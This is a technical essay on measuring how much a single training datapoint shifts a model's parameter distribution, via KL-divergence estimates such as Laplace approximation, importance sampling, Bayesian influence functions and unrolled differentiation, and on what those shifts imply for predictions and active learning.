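Under standard regularity conditions, the relative error of the Laplace approximation shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of datapoints. *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) cites this well-known guarantee as a reason to trust the method in deep learning, where n is very large. But the conditions, as listed in *The relative value of interventional and observational samples* (2026), require a Hessian whose determinant stays away from zero, and they exclude distant parameter settings that fit equally well. Neural networks commonly violate both. The number of weights is a further problem, and *High-dimensional Laplace asymptotics up to the concentration threshold* (2026) quotes doubts about the approximation's accuracy in models with many predictors.

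If the loss is flat in some direction, the Hessian has no inverse and the Gaussian would be infinitely wide in that direction. For weights that have no effect on the model's output, weight decay provides the same small curvature with and without the datapoint, so their contributions to LSI cancel.

The harder case is a loss, such as θ⁴, that has zero curvature at its minimum but still rises further away. The exact posterior has a variance of 0.34, but the zero curvature makes the Laplace variance infinite. An added point with loss ½(θ − 1)² has an exact sample information of 0.12 nats, but its LSI is infinite. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of the Hessian, but the score then depends mainly on that arbitrary constant. LSI is 2.5 nats with damping of 0.01 and 4.8 nats with damping of 0.0001.

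*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* uses the Laplace approximation for geometric intuition but calls it "not strictly valid" for real networks. For some trained networks, the Hessian has negative curvature, so no Gaussian exists. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that the standard fixes for such Hessians change what an influence function estimates, so it no longer matches the effect of leaving a point out.

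The Riemannian Laplace approximation is a more flexible alternative that bends the Gaussian to follow the shape of the loss. Kaiser and colleagues tried it, but it yields only samples, so they had to estimate the two densities before comparing them. The estimates failed when the distributions were very similar, as they usually are when only one datapoint differs.

### Unconverged training

The derivation assumes that the gradient is zero, but practitioners often stop training earlier. In the running example, stopping at ηt = 0.1 gives a weight of 0.55 if the training set includes the point with input 1 and label 3, and 0.33 if it doesn't. Applying the LSI formula to those weights gives 0.11 nats, compared with 0.33 nats after full training.

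The ranking of datapoints may be more robust than the size of their divergences. Kaiser and colleagues trained for 1,000 epochs and compared the rankings during training with the final one. After a short warm-up, the ranking stayed largely the same. Partly trained models may therefore be good enough to rank datapoints, at least with a probe.

### Equivalent but distant solutions

In a model that predicts θ²x, the weights θ = 1 and θ = −1 are equivalent. Suppose the training set contains four points with input 1 and label 1, and we add a fifth copy. The curvature at either solution rises from 16 to 20. If training ends at 1 both with and without the fifth copy, LSI is 0.012 nats. If it ends at 1 without the copy and at −1 with it, LSI is 32 nats, although the predictions are identical. The exact posterior covers both solutions and hardly changes when the copy is added.

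Kaiser and colleagues prefer retraining to influence functions partly because omitting one example early in training can redirect the whole run. But if the redirected run ends in a distant solution, LSI counts the entire distance as the datapoint's effect, even if the two solutions are equivalent. Large networks have vast numbers of equivalent solutions, since reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the network's output.

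Their set-up reduces this risk because the probe is small, its input features are fixed, and each training step uses the whole dataset, so batch order has no effect. They also average over three seeds, but one run that ends far away can still dominate the average. The formula ½gᵀH⁻¹g avoids the problem because it needs only one trained network, but it misses cases in which the point really does lead training to a different kind of solution.

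### Language models

Kaiser and colleagues' only test of LSI on text used a probe on BERT features. They expect the method to extend to large language models through K-FAC, but leave this to future work. A diagonal Hessian for GPT-2 small would need only 124 million entries, so the greater obstacle is retraining the model for every datapoint.

Sindlinger and colleagues provided related evidence in 2026, though they studied influence functions rather than the KL divergence. They trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. After checking that the models learned the construction or fact from those sentences, they tested whether influence functions could identify those sentences. They compared K-FAC, a simpler approximation built from gradients, and no curvature correction.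 The highest-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but many did not contain the construction or fact, and the results varied with the setting.

These scores can't serve as estimates of sample information, even when a sentence is paired with itself. Sindlinger and colleagues rescale each gradient to unit length after the curvature correction, so that examples with unusually large gradients don't dominate. Every sentence then has a score of 1 with itself, however far it moved the weights.

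## Estimating the shift from many sampled or retrained models

The Laplace approximation replaces the parameter distribution with a Gaussian, whatever its real shape. A large collection of sampled models can approximate the real shape, and for Bayesian posteriors, one collection can be enough to estimate the shift from every datapoint.

### Reweighting posterior samples

Importance sampling reweights draws from one posterior to estimate averages under another. To imitate removing the point, a statistician can draw many parameter settings from p1, the posterior that includes the point, and weight each draw θ in proportion to p0(θ)/p1(θ), which is proportional to exp(ℓ(θ)). Draws that fit the point badly therefore count for more. When the loss is the negative log-likelihood, exp(ℓ(θ)) equals 1/p(y | x, θ), the form used in *Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for large data* (2019). To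 imitate adding a point, she can draw from p0 and weight each draw by exp(−ℓ(θ)).

Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size, which is the number of draws from p0 that the weighted draws are equivalent to. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, after the weights are scaled to add up to one. For the point with input 1 and label 3 in the running example, 1,000 draws from p1 are equivalent to about 330 draws from p0.

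Estimates of the effect of removing a point can be much worse than this. With the point at input 10 and label 10, the weight has a standard deviation of 0.098 (p1), and without it 0.5 (p0). About a third of p0 lies more than 0.5 from the mean, but only about one in three million draws from p1 does. A draw five standard deviations from the mean of p1 would count about 166,000 times as much as one at the mean, so it would dominate the estimate if it turned up. If no such draw turns up, the estimate covers only the centre of p0.

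The effect of adding the same point is easy to estimate, because p0 already covers the narrow region where p1 lies. Here 1,000 draws from p0 give about as much precision as 275 draws from p1.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) explain the difference in *The sample size required in importance sampling*. They prove that, in a fairly general setting, the number of draws required is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence of the target from the distribution that supplied the draws. Removing a point therefore takes about exp(KL(p0||p1)) draws, and adding it takes about exp(KL(p1||p0)). For the point with input 10 and label 10, removal takes about 53,000 draws and addition takes about 3. So a high leave-one-in influence also indicates that removing the point by reweighting will take many draws.

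The method begins to work at these thresholds, but accuracy may improve slowly beyond them. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) uses the theorem to derive an error bound that shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many draws. Adding data can require a large sample too. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) studies how the required sample grows as the observation noise falls, the prior widens or the number of dimensions rises, all of which make the two distributions differ more.

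The formula for sample information, log E1[exp(ℓ)] − E1[ℓ], is also unstable because E1[exp(ℓ)] is the average removal weight. A sample that misses the rare large weights usually gives too low a score.

In linear regression with known noise, removal weights have infinite variance when the point's leverage q is ½ or more. The point with input 2 and label 4 has a leverage of exactly ½, so its weights have infinite variance even though its leave-one-in influence is only 1.15 nats. The divergence stays finite because it averages the logarithm of the weights, which reduces the effect of the rare large ones.

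*Case-deletion importance sampling estimators* (Epifani, MacEachern and Peruggia, 2008) covers regressions in which the noise variance is also unknown. The weights then have finite variance only if the deleted point's leverage is below ½, there is enough data and the residual is sufficiently small. The paper also extends these conditions to groups of points. The estimate is more stable when more of the weights' moments (the averages of their powers) are finite, and Epifani and colleagues suggest using the number of finite moments as a measure of influence.

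### Pareto-smoothed importance sampling

*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2015) stabilises the estimate by modelling the largest weights. Given S draws, the method fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest 3√S weights, or to the largest fifth if that is fewer. For 1,000 draws, this is about 95 weights. It then replaces these weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution, capped at the largest original weight. The smoothing introduces a small bias but reduces the variance.

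The fitted curve's shape parameter, k, describes how heavy the tail is. When k is positive, the weights have finite moments only up to order 1/k, so their variance is finite when k is below ½. In experiments, Vehtari and colleagues found the smoothed estimates reliable up to an estimated k of about 0.7. Above that, accuracy often improves too slowly with more samples to be useful, and the method issues a warning.

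For linear regression with known noise, the theoretical value of k is the point's leverage. It is 0.2 for the point with input 1, 0.5 for input 2 and 0.96 for input 10. Estimates from a finite sample can be higher, especially if the residual is large.

The estimated k is also useful when the weights are bounded and so have finite variance. In high dimensions, bounded weights can still differ by several orders of magnitude, and then a few draws dominate as they would if the variance were infinite.

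When k exceeds 0.7, *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (2015) suggests sampling directly from the posterior that excludes the point. This takes about as much computation as sampling the original posterior, so it is practical only if few points exceed the threshold. Those points tend to be the influential ones that the analyst most wants to score.

### Langevin sampling around a trained network

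Sampling the whole posterior of a large neural network is generally intractable. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, instead sample the region around one set of trained weights, θ̂. They use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which repeats the update

θ ← θ − (ε/2) [ (nβ/m) Σ ∇ℓ_k(θ) + γ(θ − θ̂) ] + noise of variance ε

The sum runs over a random batch of m training examples, and the factor n/m scales it up to the full dataset of n. The step size is ε, and β is the inverse temperature. Without the noise, the weights would settle at a minimum. The noise keeps pushing them away from it, and with small steps their long-run distribution approximates a Gibbs distribution.

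The running example shows why the steps must be small. With β = 1, no γ term and exact gradients, the weight's variance should be 0.2 once the dataset includes the point with input 1 and label 3. A step size of 0.1 gives a variance of 0.229, and a step size of 0.01 gives 0.2025.

The γ term pulls the weights back towards θ̂. It has the same effect as replacing the prior with a Gaussian centred on θ̂, and it stops the sampler from drifting far along flat directions or into another solution. Damping the Hessian with γ corresponds to the same Gaussian.

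The algorithm runs several independent chains, each starting at θ̂. At each step, it records the loss on every training example under study and every test example of interest, then draws a batch and updates the weights. After the last step, it computes the covariances between the recorded losses. The method needs no Hessian and no retraining, but each step requires a pass through all the examples under study.

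### From the Bayesian influence function to the KL divergence

The Bayesian influence function describes how the average of some quantity φ over the parameter distribution changes as a datapoint's weight w in the loss changes. With L again denoting the loss on the other data, the average is

E_w[φ] = ∫ φ exp(−L − wℓ) dθ / ∫ exp(−L − wℓ) dθ

Differentiating the numerator contributes −E_w[φℓ], and differentiating the denominator contributes E_w[φ]E_w[ℓ]. Together they give

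dE_w[φ]/dw = −Cov_w(ℓ, φ)

The Bayesian influence function is this derivative at w = 1. Kreer and colleagues usually take φ to be the loss on a test example. If φ is the datapoint's own loss, the covariance becomes a variance, and the point's influence on its own loss is −Var1[ℓ]. By the variance rule, half of that variance approximates the sample information, so

KL(p1||p0) ≈ −½ × the point's Bayesian influence on its own loss

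For the point with input 1 and label 3, this estimate is 0.266 nats. The gradient of the point's loss contributes 0.256 nats and the curvature contributes 0.010. An ordinary influence function captures only the gradient's contribution. For the point with input 10 and label 10, the entire estimate of 0.23 nats comes from the curvature, so only the Bayesian influence function detects that point's effect.

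The γ term lowers the scores. In the running example, adding it with γ = 5 and the pull centred on 1.4 reduces the estimate for the point with label 3 from 0.266 to 0.13 nats. Removing the point would then move the mean weight by 0.18 instead of 0.4, because the pull towards 1.4 remains.

Temperature also affects the scale. At temperature T, dividing the variance by T² gives a divergence in nats between two distributions at that temperature. In their main retraining experiment, Kreer and colleagues set nβ to 200 for a dataset of 47,500 images, which corresponds to a temperature of about 240, and set γ to 10,000. In a flat direction, this γ limits the standard deviation to 0.01. Scores from such a set-up may rank datapoints well, but they give little information about the size of the divergence at temperature 1 without the pull. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no rigorous account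 of how to choose β and γ, which are part of the definition of the distribution.

### Tests of the Bayesian influence function

The main experiment used ResNet-9, an image classifier with 1,972,792 parameters, on CIFAR-10. Kreer and colleagues estimated influences from four chains of 100 draws each. They then retrained the network 100 times on random subsets of the images and recorded the loss on each of 10,000 test images. They predicted these losses by adding up the influences of the images in each subset. The linear datamodelling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses.

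The Bayesian influence function performed about as well as EK-FAC, a refinement of the K-FAC approximation to the Hessian. It did slightly better when there were few candidate training images and slightly worse when there were many, though the second difference was within the margin of error. Both methods did better than TRAK and a simple comparison of gradients. However, the scores varied substantially between five repetitions with different random seeds. Kreer and colleagues suggest that either the test is unreliable or influence functions in general miss the true effect of individual examples.

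The results for language were weaker. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, on 100 random halves of a set of 4,096 Wikipedia sequences. EK-FAC scored 0.221, the comparison of gradients 0.198 and the Bayesian influence function 0.110, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.13. The 0.110 was the best result from a wide search over sampler settings. They attribute this low score to the difficulty of sampling rather than to the definition of influence. They may be right, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

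The method's main advantage is its speed on large models. On the largest Pythia models tested, the Bayesian influence function was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC for a small set of 400 training sequences and 18 queries, mostly because EK-FAC must first fit its approximation to the Hessian. On ResNet-9, however, EK-FAC was about five times faster. The team's conference slides, *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution* (2026), give the current limits as models of about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens of text.

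These experiments test the covariance between losses on different examples, but the KL divergence depends on the variance of a single example's loss, which the experiments do not test directly.

### Comparing distributions over training runs

Mlodozeniec and colleagues study the models that ordinary training produces instead of sampling a posterior. They choose a measurement, such as the model's output for one input, and compare its distribution over training runs with and without a datapoint. Their distributional influence is any measure of how these two distributions differ, such as the change in mean or variance, or a distance. If the measurement is the full list of weights and the difference is the KL divergence, the result is one of the two scores defined earlier, depending on the direction of the divergence.

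Getting the second distribution by retraining would be expensive. Unrolled differentiation estimates it by following how a small change in the datapoint's weight would affect each step of training. Let r_t be the response after t steps, meaning the rate at which the model's weights change as the datapoint's weight in the loss falls. For SGD with learning rate η, it follows the rule

r_{t+1} = (I − ηH_t) r_t + η g_t

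Here H_t is the Hessian of the average loss on the current batch. If the batch contains the datapoint, g_t is the gradient of the datapoint's loss divided by the batch size. Otherwise, g_t is zero. The first term updates the earlier response using the curvature of the loss, and the second adds the datapoint's direct effect at the current step. Because the method tracks r_t during training, it doesn't require storing every intermediate model. However, it requires a separate response for each datapoint or group.

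Unrolled differentiation doesn't require training to have converged, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* notes. In the running example, adding the point labelled 3 moved the weight by 0.22 when training stopped early, at ηt = 0.1. Unrolled differentiation estimates 0.21, whereas an influence function computed at the weight where training stopped gives 0.49. After full training, both methods give 0.32, and the true change is 0.4.

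Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a more general version of this agreement. If SGD converges to a local minimum and the loss and learning rate meet certain conditions, the response converges to the influence function, except for a component along flat directions. In a regression task, the correlation between the two methods' predictions reached about 90% late in training.

One way to estimate a whole distribution is to train many models on the full data and shift each one by its own response to removing the datapoint. The shifted models serve as approximate samples from training without the datapoint. In tests on small networks, only unrolled differentiation, and not the influence-function methods, captured how removing groups of examples changed the variance of the outputs.

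### Removing a single point

Earlier studies had found that influence functions poorly predict the effect of removing a single training point. To find out why, Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete from its ingredients. They removed single examples, retrained, and compared the outputs with the predictions of unrolled differentiation.

For individual runs, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero, because outputs varied widely across seeds and the distributions for different removed examples almost coincided. Averaging over hundreds of seeds per distribution revealed slight differences in their means, and the correlation between predicted and actual means approached 90%. The retrained models used different seeds from the original models, so the result did not depend on matching initial weights or batch orders.

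A near-zero correlation from a few runs therefore does not prove that a datapoint had no effect or that the attribution method failed. But the experiment covers only one small regression network and measures shifts in the mean output. Detecting a change in the distribution of all the weights is much harder.

### Why the KL divergence is hard to estimate from runs

Two finite sets of trained models rarely share a parameter setting, so a finite estimate of the KL divergence requires estimating the probability between the samples. A fitted Gaussian doesn't work when there are fewer runs than weights, because its covariance matrix has no inverse.

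Even if the covariance is known, the means have to be estimated, and their errors add up over the weights. Suppose two groups of 500 runs come from the same Gaussian with d weights. The true divergence is zero, but the estimate averages d/500 nats. The concrete network has about 34,000 weights, so the estimate would average about 69 nats. For a single output, the same calculation gives 0.002 nats.

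Mlodozeniec and colleagues recommend the Wasserstein distance for comparing outputs because it captures more than the change in the mean and is easy to compute. Their version is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two samples of a single output that are the same size, we can sort both samples, pair their values in order and take the root mean square of the differences. The result is finite even if the samples share no values.

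The choice of distance affects which data appear influential. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues ranked random subsets of the training data by Wasserstein distance and by the change in the mean, only about half of the most influential 10% were the same in both rankings.

However, the Wasserstein distance is no substitute for the KL divergence. In the running example, the point with input 1 and label 3 and the point with input 10 and label 10 each move the weight's distribution by a Wasserstein distance of 0.40, but their leave-one-in influences are 0.41 and 10.87 nats, respectively. The second point narrows the distribution without moving its mean. Like other distances, the Wasserstein distance depends on the units of the weights.

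### Retrained models are not Gibbs samples

The loss identity, E0[ℓ] + log E0[exp(−ℓ)], is exact only when the models are sampled from a Gibbs distribution. In that case it seems to avoid the estimation problem, because it needs only one number per model, however many weights there are. When applied to ordinary training runs, it can overestimate or underestimate the divergence.

In the running example, every full training run without the point labelled 3 ends at a weight of 1. The loss on the point is 2 in every run, so the formula gives zero. But training on the point moves every run to 1.4, so the true divergence between the two distributions over runs is infinite.

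The identity treats training on a datapoint as a reweighting of models that already exist, but real training can produce weights that none of those models have. Suppose a network's loss on an unusual example is between 4.9 and 5.1 in every run trained without it, and almost zero in every run trained with it. The formula gives a shift of only about 0.002 nats, because the loss barely varies across the runs without the example. No reweighting of those runs could bring the average loss below 4.9.

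The formula's estimate can also include differences caused by the seed rather than the data. Suppose half the runs without a datapoint have a loss of 0 on it and the other half a loss of 5, purely because of their initial weights. The formula gives 1.8 nats, because under a Gibbs distribution, adding the datapoint would raise the share of models with a loss of 0 from 50% to 99%. If adding the datapoint in real training leaves the split unchanged, the actual shift may be close to zero.

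Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a theorem about the Gibbs distribution at very low temperatures. When a datapoint's weight changes slightly, moving each sample by its influence function is the small shift that best approximates the new distribution, as measured by KL divergence. The theorem covers only datapoints whose loss is the same at every global minimum, and it does not establish how close SGD comes to a Gibbs distribution.

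Training a few models with the datapoint is a practical way to check the Gibbs assumption. If the assumption holds, the point's average loss over the models trained without it, weighted by exp(−ℓ), should match its average loss over the models trained with it. For the unusual datapoint in the example, the first average would be about 5 and the second almost zero, so the formula's score would be meaningless for that point.

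## What a shift in parameters says about predictions

Most people who train a model care about its predictions rather than its parameters. The training data affects predictions only through the parameters, so the divergence between two parameter distributions limits how much the predictions can change. It does not determine which predictions change or whether they improve.

### Bounds on the change in predictions

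Take a test input and record the outputs of many models drawn from p0, then do the same for p1. The data-processing inequality states that the divergence between these two distributions of outputs is never larger than the divergence between the parameter distributions. The reason is that the parameter divergence splits into two parts:

KL(parameters) = KL(outputs) + average KL(parameters, given the output)

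The last term compares p0 with p1 among models that give the same output, and like any KL divergence it can't be negative. The inequality holds in both directions of the divergence, and it also holds for anything else we can calculate from a model, such as its accuracy on a test set.

For a Gibbs distribution, the last term is zero at the new point's own input. The ratio of p0 to p1 depends on the parameters only through the loss on the new point, which depends on them only through the model's output at that input. Adding the point therefore doesn't change the relative probabilities of two models that have the same output there. The outputs at that input shift by exactly as many nats as the parameters do. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) proves a matching result for distributions over functions, where the divergence depends only on the function's values at the observed inputs.

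A shift in an exact posterior therefore always changes the predictions for the new point, but a trained network's parameters can shift without changing its predictions. For example, the model θ²x makes the same predictions when its weight θ is 1 as when it is −1.

In the running example, the point with input 1 and label 3 has a leave-one-in influence of 0.413 nats. The divergence is the same for the outputs at input 1 and at input 10, because the weight can be calculated from either output. The average output rises by 0.4 at input 1 and by 4 at input 10, but the divergence measures each change relative to the spread of the outputs, which is also ten times wider at input 10. If we compare the distributions of new labels at input 1 instead, the divergence falls to 0.067 nats, because the label noise obscures much of the shift.

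Pinsker's inequality turns a divergence into a limit on an average. Let h be any quantity between 0 and 1, such as a model's accuracy or a loss with those limits, and let K be either of the two divergences. Then

|E1[h] − E0[h]| ≤ √(K/2)

For a loss between 0 and B, the limit is B times as large. Cross-entropy has no maximum, so the inequality doesn't apply to it directly.

The sample information of the point labelled 3 is 0.332 nats, which gives a limit of 0.41. Adding the point raises the probability that the weight exceeds 1.2 from 0.34 to 0.67. This change of 0.33 is fairly close to the limit, but most quantities change much less. The highest scores that Kaiser and colleagues plot for CIFAR-10 are about 0.06 nats, which would allow average accuracy to change by 17 percentage points, far more than anyone would expect from removing one image out of 50,000. The limit is loose because it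 has to hold for every test set, including one that consists only of the removed image. The inequality guarantees a change of at most one percentage point only if the score is 0.0002 nats or less, and it gives no useful limit above 2 nats.

### Influence as a covariance

For small shifts, a sharper statement is possible. Let φ be any output of the model, such as its loss on a test example. The derivative behind the Bayesian influence function, taken at the point where the new datapoint has no weight, gives

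E1[φ] − E0[φ] ≈ −Cov0(ℓ, φ)

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. By the variance rule, the standard deviation of ℓ is about √(2K), so

E1[φ] − E0[φ] ≈ −ρ × √(2K) × SD0(φ)

Here ρ is the correlation, across models drawn from p0, between the loss on the new point and φ. Since ρ lies between −1 and 1, the change is at most about √(2K) standard deviations of φ. If φ lies between 0 and 1, its standard deviation is at most ½, so the change is at most about √(K/2), the same limit as Pinsker's.

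The divergence K measures how much a datapoint shifts the parameters and is the same for every output, while ρ measures how relevant that shift is to a particular output. If φ is a test loss, a positive ρ means that models that fit the new point well also tend to fit the test example well, so adding the point lowers the test loss. A negative ρ means that adding the point raises the test loss.

For the point with input 0.2 and label 2.2, K is 0.0198 and the weight's standard deviation is 0.5, so the average weight should move by at most about 0.1, and it moves by 0.099. If K is the sample information and φ has a Gaussian distribution under p0, as the weight does here, the limit holds for shifts of any size. For the point labelled 3, the limit is then 0.407, and the average weight moves by 0.4.

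Without that condition, the approximation can fail badly when training on a datapoint makes a rare kind of model common. In the earlier example, where 1% of models had a loss of 0 on a point and the rest had a loss of 5, K was 0.86 nats. The covariance formula limits the change in the point's own average loss to about 0.65, but training on the point lowers it by 2.95. Pinsker's inequality still holds.

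*Bayesian Measures of Leverage and Influence* arranges these covariances in a matrix with a row and a column for each training point. The off-diagonal entries describe how two points affect each other's losses. Each diagonal entry is the variance of one point's loss, which is about twice its sample information, so the KL divergence uses only the diagonal.

The sum of the diagonal entries does carry some information about new data. A model's loss on its training data is usually lower than its loss on new data, because the model was fitted to the training data. The Widely Applicable Information Criterion (WAIC), a standard tool for comparing Bayesian models, corrects for this by adding the average diagonal entry to the average training loss. In large samples, WAIC is an approximately unbiased estimate of the loss on new data, even if the model is wrong. The gap between the two losses is thus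 about twice the average sample information. This holds for the dataset as a whole, so we can't use it to identify the points that widen the gap.

### Averages and single models

Both bounds are about averages over many models, but most people train only one. As in the earlier example with two seeds, adding a datapoint could make the seeds swap models, which leaves the divergence at zero. If only one of the two models classifies a test image correctly, average accuracy on that image stays at 50%, but the seed that used to give a correct prediction now gives a wrong one.

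If the divergence K is small, we could pair models from p0 with models from p1 so that at most a fraction √(K/2) of the pairs differ. Training with and without the datapoint from the same seed also produces pairs, but they may not be the same pairs.

The guarantee is therefore most useful to someone who averages the predictions of many models. It also requires the true divergence. If a score comes from adding noise to the finished weights, the guarantee covers the noisy networks, not the original ones. A Laplace estimate comes with no guarantee, since it may be lower than the true divergence.

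### Two things the score leaves out

The limits of the measure are easier to see with two weights. Suppose the model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and that under p0 both weights have mean 1 and their covariance matrix is the identity. We add a point with input (1, 0) and label 3. The model's mean prediction was 1, so the residual is 2. The prediction variance is 1 and the leave-one-in influence is 1.153 nats, as for the point with input 2 and label 4 in the one-weight model.

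| Test input | Output without the point | Output with the point | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | mean 1, variance 1 | mean 2, variance 0.5 | 1.153 |
| (1, 1) | mean 2, variance 2 | mean 3, variance 1.5 | 0.356 |
| (0, 1) | mean 1, variance 1 | mean 1, variance 1 | 0 |

The new point affects only the first weight, so it doesn't help someone who needs predictions only at (0, 1). If the weights instead had a correlation of 0.9 under p0, the point would have the same score but would raise the average prediction at (0, 1) by 0.9.

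A high score can also come from either a very useful datapoint or a very harmful one, because the score has no sign. A label of −1 is as far below the prediction as a label of 3 is above it. Frehr and colleagues found that in linear regression, influence depends on the square of the residual, so both labels score 1.153 nats. If the correct value at (1, 0) is 3, the expected loss there is 2.5 before training on either point. Training on the label 3 reduces it to 0.75, and training on the label −1 raises it to 4.75.

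### Functional sample information

Harutyunyan and colleagues deal with the first limitation by measuring the shift in the predictions themselves. They train once with the datapoint and once without it, add Gaussian noise of variance σ² to the outputs, and average the KL divergence over test inputs. This is functional sample information. With f₁ and f₀ for the two trained networks, it equals

(1 / 2σ²) × E_x[ ‖f₁(x) − f₀(x)‖² ]

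which is the average squared change in the outputs, up to a constant. Changing σ rescales all the scores equally, so it can't change their order. By contrast, noise in the weights could reverse the order of two datapoints. The researcher now has to choose the test inputs instead.

A first-order expansion of the outputs connects this measure to the weights:

functional sample information ≈ (1 / 2σ²) (θ₁ − θ₀)ᵀ F (θ₁ − θ₀)

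F is the Fisher information matrix, here the average of ∇f ∇fᵀ over test inputs, where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. It converts a change in the weights into a change in the outputs. The formula has the same form as the score for noisy weights, with noise covariance σ²F⁻¹. This amounts to adding much more noise to weights that hardly affect the test predictions than to weights that affect them strongly.

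In the two-weight example, the point with label 3 changes the mean weights by (1, 0). If every test input is (0, 1), the diagonal entry of F for the first weight is zero, so the score is zero. If half the test inputs are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1), F is half the identity matrix and the score is 0.25 nats with σ = 1.

For a linearised network the expansion is exact, and Harutyunyan and colleagues compare it with the score that uses Langevin-type noise in the weights. That score weighs each parameter change by the Hessian of the training loss. Functional sample information instead uses the Hessian of the validation loss, without the weight penalty. The two scores can therefore give different results when the validation data differ from the training data. The functional version takes less computation because it never requires the weights, so Harutyunyan and colleagues used it for most of their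 experiments.

The scores depend on the network as well as on the datapoint. For 1,000 images of cats and dogs, functional sample information computed with ResNet-50 had a correlation of about 0.45 with the scores from DenseNet-121, a network with a different design. Two sets of scores from ResNet-18 had a correlation of about 0.36 when only the initial weights of the final classification layer differed. The scores evidently reflect the image in part, but a ranking from one network only roughly predicts the ranking from another.

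Functional sample information has no sign either, because it squares the changes. Like the score for noisy weights, it also doesn't measure changes in spread, because it compares two single networks.

### Comparing distributions of predictions

Ye and colleagues define leave-one-out distinguishability as the distance between the distributions of a model's outputs, on one or more chosen inputs, when the model is trained with and without a datapoint. They mainly use the KL divergence as the distance, because it bounds how well anyone who sees the outputs can tell whether the datapoint was in the training set.

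With other distances, their definition reduces to older measures. Using the difference in average loss on a test example gives the quantity that influence functions estimate. Using the difference in average accuracy on the datapoint itself gives a standard definition of memorisation, which is how much more often models label a datapoint correctly when they have trained on it.

Pinsker's inequality connects memorisation to the parameter divergence. If training on a datapoint raises the share of models that label it correctly by m, the divergence must be at least 2m². For example, a rise from 5% to 95% requires a divergence of at least 1.62 nats. Estimating a divergence over millions of weights from a limited number of training runs is difficult, but researchers can estimate this lower limit by counting correct answers with and without the datapoint. The limit holds whether or not the runs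 follow a Gibbs distribution.

Ye and colleagues also asked which input reveals most about the datapoint. For Gaussian processes that meet two conditions on the kernel, they prove that the divergence is stationary at the datapoint's own input, meaning that a tiny change to the input has no first-order effect on the divergence. In their image experiments, the divergence was highest at the datapoint's own input, and also querying the model on other inputs barely increased it. The equality described above explains both findings, since the outputs at that input already contain the entire shift. For neural networks trained by SGD, the divergence peaked within a small perturbation of the datapoint. They also reconstructed training images by searching for the input with the largest divergence.

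Millar and Stewart define a local version of the same idea. Their local influence is the posterior variance of an observation's log-likelihood, and they apply the calculation behind it to the predictive density, the distribution of a future observation. Updating the posterior on a possible future observation gives a new expected log-likelihood for the original observation. The measure is the variance of that expectation over possible future observations.

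The variance of an expectation is never larger than the total variance, so the predictive measure can't exceed the parameter measure. For the point with input 1 and label 3, the parameter measure is 0.532. The predictive measure is 0.086 for a future observation at input 1, where label noise obscures most of the change in the weight. It is 0.506 for one at input 10, because that observation determines the weight almost exactly.

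### Changes in spread

A datapoint can change how much predictions vary without changing their average much. In the running example, removing the point with input 10 and label 10 leaves the average prediction at input 1 unchanged, but the prediction's standard deviation rises from 0.098 to 0.5. If the correct value is 1, the expected loss of a single model drawn from the posterior rises from 0.005 to 0.125, while the loss of the averaged prediction stays at zero. Whether the datapoint matters for accuracy depends on whether people use one model or the average prediction of many.

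Mlodozeniec and colleagues found the same pattern in the small regression problem described earlier, where removing one datapoint mainly made the predictions more variable. That datapoint had the largest Wasserstein distance at a chosen test input, but removing a different datapoint moved the average prediction most.

They then used influence functions to look for handwritten digits in MNIST whose removal would make a network's outputs less variable. Retraining without these digits reduced the variance as predicted, and they were different from the digits that most affected the average output. This method could help someone choose which examples to leave out so that training gives similar results every time.

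The KL divergence responds to changes in both the average and the spread, an advantage over functional sample information and most influence functions. But it combines them in one number, so you can't tell from the score alone which of the two changed.

### The same problem in active learning

In active learning, a researcher chooses which unlabelled inputs to pay to have labelled. The labels are unknown at that point, so the usual method averages each input's sample information over its possible labels, weighted by their probability under the current model. This average is the input's expected information gain. Researchers often call it the BALD score, after Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, the method that made it popular. In linear regression with noise variance 1, it equals ½ ln(1 + s²), so the inputs with the most uncertain predictions score highest.

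*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) argues that the shift in parameters is the wrong target when the goal is prediction. It proposes the expected predictive information gain (EPIG), which measures how much a candidate's label would reduce uncertainty about the label of a random test input. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the idea to a 1992 proposal by MacKay.

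The two criteria can lead to opposite choices. In the two-weight example, suppose the only test input is (0, 1) and the candidates are (3, 0) and (0, 1).

| Candidate input | Expected gain in parameters (nats) | Expected gain in predictions (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 1.151 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.347 | 0.144 |

The first candidate would reveal a lot about a weight that the test prediction doesn't use.

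Bickford Smith and colleagues show that the gap can grow without limit. They consider a Gaussian process whose values at distant inputs are almost independent, and they are interested only in predictions for inputs between 0 and 1. The training labels are at inputs M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M². As M grows, these inputs get further apart and further from the region of interest. Each label adds about 0.35 nats of information about the function, so the total grows without limit, while the information about the predictions of interest falls towards zero.

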